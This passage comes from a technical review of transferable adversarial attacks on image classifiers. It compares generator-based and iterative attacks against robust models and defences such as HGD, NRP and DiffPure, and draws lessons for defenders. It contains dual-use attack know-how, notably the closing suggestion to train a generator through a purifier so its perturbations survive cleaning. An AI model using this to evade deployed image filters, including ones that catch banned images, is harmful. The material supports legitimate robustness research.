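The budget makes this worse, because each pixel can change by at most 16, so strengthening one pattern leaves less room for others. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the surrogate responds three times as strongly to fine patterns as to broad ones, and that a robust model responds only to broad ones, as strongly as the surrogate does. Early in training, the generator splits its budget equally between the two, so its effect is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 on the surrogate and 0.5 on the robust model. The surrogate's gradient pushes the generator towards fine patterns, and it later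 puts 90% of its budget into them. The effect on the surrogate rises to 2.8 and the effect on the robust model falls to 0.1.

The blur fits this account because it removes fine patterns and leaves more of the budget for broad ones. It raised the paintings generator's average success on the ensemble-trained models by 12 points but lowered its success on ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%. A 3-by-3-pixel filter with a standard deviation of 1 worked best. Larger filters made the generator's output so smooth that little of the attack remained after projection.

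If Naseer and colleagues chose the early-stopping epoch by checking success on the same three models they report, the figures above are somewhat optimistic, since an attacker can't check against an unseen victim. A fairer test would be to choose the epoch on one public robust model and attack another. This would probably work reasonably well on ensemble-trained victims, because the three models respond similarly to the attacks.

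### The same attacks on five newer defences

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The table gives the untargeted success rates of two generators and three iterative attacks against each of the benchmark's five defences.

| Defence | I-FGSM | CDA | LTP | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% | 69.4% | 85.7% |
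| HGD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 88.9% | 75.3% |

The success rates in the first row include images that the model would have misclassified without any attack. Wang and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained model's clean error, but the weakest attack on it, a generator called ADA, scores 38.4%. Unless ADA happens to correct some of the model's mistakes, the clean error is no higher than that. It is probably not much lower, because more than a dozen weak attacks score between 39% and 41% on this model, although their success on VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 72.6%. If they were doing real damage to the robust model, they would be unlikely to score so similarly.

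Taking 38.4% as the clean error, the model gets 61.6% of the images right before an attack, and each attack adds the following:

| Attack | Points added | Share of the model's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.3 | 2% |
| LTP | 2.7 | 4% |
| CDA | 3.7 | 6% |
| OPS | 22.5 | 37% |
| DRA | 32.4 | 53% |

If the true clean error were 35%, every figure in the middle column would rise by 3.4 points, but CDA and LTP would still be far behind OPS and DRA. LTP scores only 1.4 points above I-FGSM, compared with a lead of nearly 68 points on ordinary victim models.

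The results differ greatly from those on the ensemble-trained models, but the two tests used different surrogates, and CDA transfers unusually well from Inception-v3. Blurring gives better evidence that the two kinds of training differ. TIM, which blurs the gradient of MI-FGSM, scores 41.7% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model, compared with 40.6% for plain MI-FGSM. In the 2019 test, adding a blur to DIM more than doubled its success on the ensemble-trained models.

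Results against randomised smoothing are similar. I-FGSM scores 26.2%, the lowest of any untargeted attack in the benchmark, so the clean error is probably close to that figure. CDA scores about five points higher than I-FGSM and LTP about three, while OPS scores 43 points higher and DRA nearly 60.

HGD stops weak attacks, holding ADA to 1.4% success, but offers almost no protection against strong ones. MEF and L2T, two of the better iterative attacks, succeed against it about as often as they do on average against the seven ordinary victims. LTP and CDA succeed even more often against HGD than against those victims. One likely reason is that a denoiser learns to remove the kind of perturbations it was trained on, which for HGD were simple gradient-based ones, so it leaves a generator's texture in place.

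NRP's results also depend on the pattern. CDA and LTP each mislead the protected classifier on about 70% of images. dSVA, the generator trained against two self-supervised transformers, misleads it on only 15.3%, although it misleads an undefended VGG-16 on 90.3%. A purifier can therefore work well against one generator and poorly against another that is similarly successful on ordinary models.

DiffPure reverses some of the usual rankings. LTP beats CDA by 11 points on ordinary victims but trails it by 6.5 against DiffPure. The best generators against DiffPure are dSVA (46.9%) and GE-AdvGAN (45.3%), which are weaker than both LTP and CDA on ordinary victims. Blurring with TIM raises MI-FGSM's success from 13.3% to 32.3%, about the same as CDA's. Broad patterns may survive the added noise better than fine ones, so blurring a generator's output would probably help too, but the benchmark has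 no separate result for a blurred CDA.

### Steering a robust model towards a chosen class

A targeted attack fails much more completely. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained TTP against ordinary ResNets and attacked ResNet-50s given various kinds of robust training. AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. Stylised training uses ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks, so that the network relies less on texture. Adversarial training taught the models to resist changes of up to 0.5 or 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.15%. The other columns show the share of images assigned to the target class, averaged over ten targets.

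| Victim's training | Clean accuracy | CDA, ε = 16 | TTP, ε = 16 | TTP, four surrogates, ε = 16 | TTP, four surrogates, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.53% | 59.79% | 73.09% | 88.79% | 89.96% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.59% | 75.93% | 87.40% | 92.96% | 94.15% |
| Stylised images only | 60.18% | 9.21% | 30.17% | 57.75% | 70.70% |
| Adversarial, up to 0.5 | 73.73% | 2.10% | 4.63% | 14.23% | 70.22% |
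| Adversarial, up to 1 | 72.05% | 0.39% | 0.56% | 1.24% | 34.21% |

Surprisingly, the model in the last row almost never assigns the target class to images changed by up to 16, even though it was trained on changes of at most 1. One explanation is that even light adversarial training makes a network ignore the subtle cues that ordinary networks share, and TTP learned its patterns from ordinary networks. But when the budget doubles to 32, the generator trained on four surrogates reaches the target on about a third of images, perhaps because it can now show the target class clearly enough for the robust model to recognise.

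Light adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy less than training only on stylised images, the other kind of training that works. The loss is at most 4.1 points, compared with 16 for stylised training, which still lets TTP succeed on 30% of images. For attacks, the table reports only targeted success, so it doesn't show how often a perturbed image that misses the target still gets a wrong label.

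Naseer and colleagues also tested four input-processing defences on VGG19-BN and DenseNet-121: JPEG compression, a version of JPEG adapted to neural networks, a median blur and NRP. Plain JPEG was the least effective. NRP was the most effective at a budget of 16 but weakened quickly as the budget grew, and the median blur was the most effective at 32. The blur also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, by 20.4 and 13.4 points on the two classifiers, compared with 2.2 and 2.6 for NRP.

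The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests the targeted generators against the same five defences as before, along with two iterative attacks:

| Defence | TTP | M3D | L2T | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 45.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| HGD | 57.8% | 80.2% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| NRP | 1.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| DiffPure | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 39.1% |

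A rate of 0.2% is two images in 1,000, while choosing among 1,000 classes at random would give about one. M3D's large lead over TTP on ordinary models disappears on the adversarially trained one. L2T, the best targeted attack on ordinary models, also fails against every defence except HGD, so the failure isn't limited to generators.

OPS is the only exception to this pattern. Oddly, it reaches the target class on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained model but on only 19.7% against an ordinary VGG-16. Its perturbations may contain features that robust models rely on more than ordinary ones do, or something in the test may favour OPS. The result needs replicating before anyone draws much from it.

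### Would a robust surrogate help?

All the generators above learned from ordinary classifiers. An obvious remedy is to train the generator against a robust classifier, using the same training loop. This surrogate would be insensitive to the same fine patterns as a robust victim, so producing them wouldn't improve the generator's loss.

The evidence for this comes from iterative attacks. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, light adversarial training of the surrogate improved the logit attack's transfer to ordinary victim models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, whose code is described on Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, also examines how to train a surrogate for transfer attacks.

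DRA's results are the strongest hint that the surrogate matters for robust victims too. Before attacking, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the real distribution of images in each class. Raising a class score then makes the image look more like that class. Adversarially trained networks often have similar gradients. In the benchmark, DRA has the highest untargeted scores against adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and it does about as well as LTP on ordinary victims. But changing the surrogate isn't enough by itself. AGS also trains its own surrogate, using adversarial examples, and scores 45.3% on the adversarially trained model, only about seven points above the estimated clean error.

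M3D's results suggest that a surrogate can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust in general. Its two surrogates keep adapting to the generator's current perturbations, yet the resulting generator does no better than TTP against the adversarially trained model. The surrogates learn from one generator's output, whereas adversarial training uses the worst perturbation it can find for each image.

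None of these works trains a generator against an adversarially trained surrogate. The experiment would be simple because suitable models already exist. A researcher could train LTP against ResNet-50s made robust to changes of size 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, then attack both ordinary and robust networks with other architectures. Too robust a surrogate could make the attack weaker. If the generator can't disturb the surrogate within the perturbation budget, it gets little useful signal, and patterns that only a very robust model responds to may not be those that ordinary victims are most sensitive to. The best surrogate for attacking ordinary victims may therefore be less robust than the best one for attacking robust victims.

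### What this means for a defender

Light adversarial training looks worthwhile if the main worry is targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer. It lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by two to four points and stopped nearly all targeted transfer from a single surrogate at the usual perturbation budget.

Protection against untargeted attacks costs more. The benchmark's adversarially trained model probably misclassifies nearly 38% of clean images. ViT, with no defence at all, misclassifies only 7.5% under I-FGSM, so its clean error is probably no higher than that. Under LTP, ViT's error is 53.5% and the robust model's is 41.1%. If a share $q$ of incoming images carries LTP's perturbation, the two models make equally many mistakes when

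$$7.5 + 46.0\,q = 38.4 + 2.7\,q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.71$. Below that share, the undefended ViT makes fewer mistakes overall. Under OPS, the break-even share is about 51%. This counts all mistakes equally, and a defender may care far more about a mistake that an attacker caused than about an ordinary one. Someone filtering banned images might accept many more routine errors in exchange for fewer deliberate ones. Someone sorting holiday photographs wouldn't.

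Defenders should also test purifiers on perturbations that the purifier didn't see in training, since HGD appears excellent against I-FGSM but useless against LTP. Generators suit this kind of test because one trained network can perturb a whole test set in minutes. Testing with generators alone would make some purifiers look stronger than they are. Against DiffPure, LTP succeeds on only 26.0% of images, while OPS, which is not a generator, succeeds on 88.9%.

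A defender could fine-tune the classifier or the purifier on a generator's output, which takes little compute to produce. This would probably stop that generator, but probably not a new one trained by the attacker, because the defender would have trained on only a narrow set of perturbations.

In these tests, the attacker also doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does could put the purifier in front of the surrogate while training the generator, because the purifier is a neural network and gradients can pass through it. The generator would then learn patterns that survive cleaning. HGD and NRP each clean an image in a single pass, so this would add little training time. DiffPure needs many passes through a diffusion model, which makes it slower for the attacker to train through and for the defender to run on every image.
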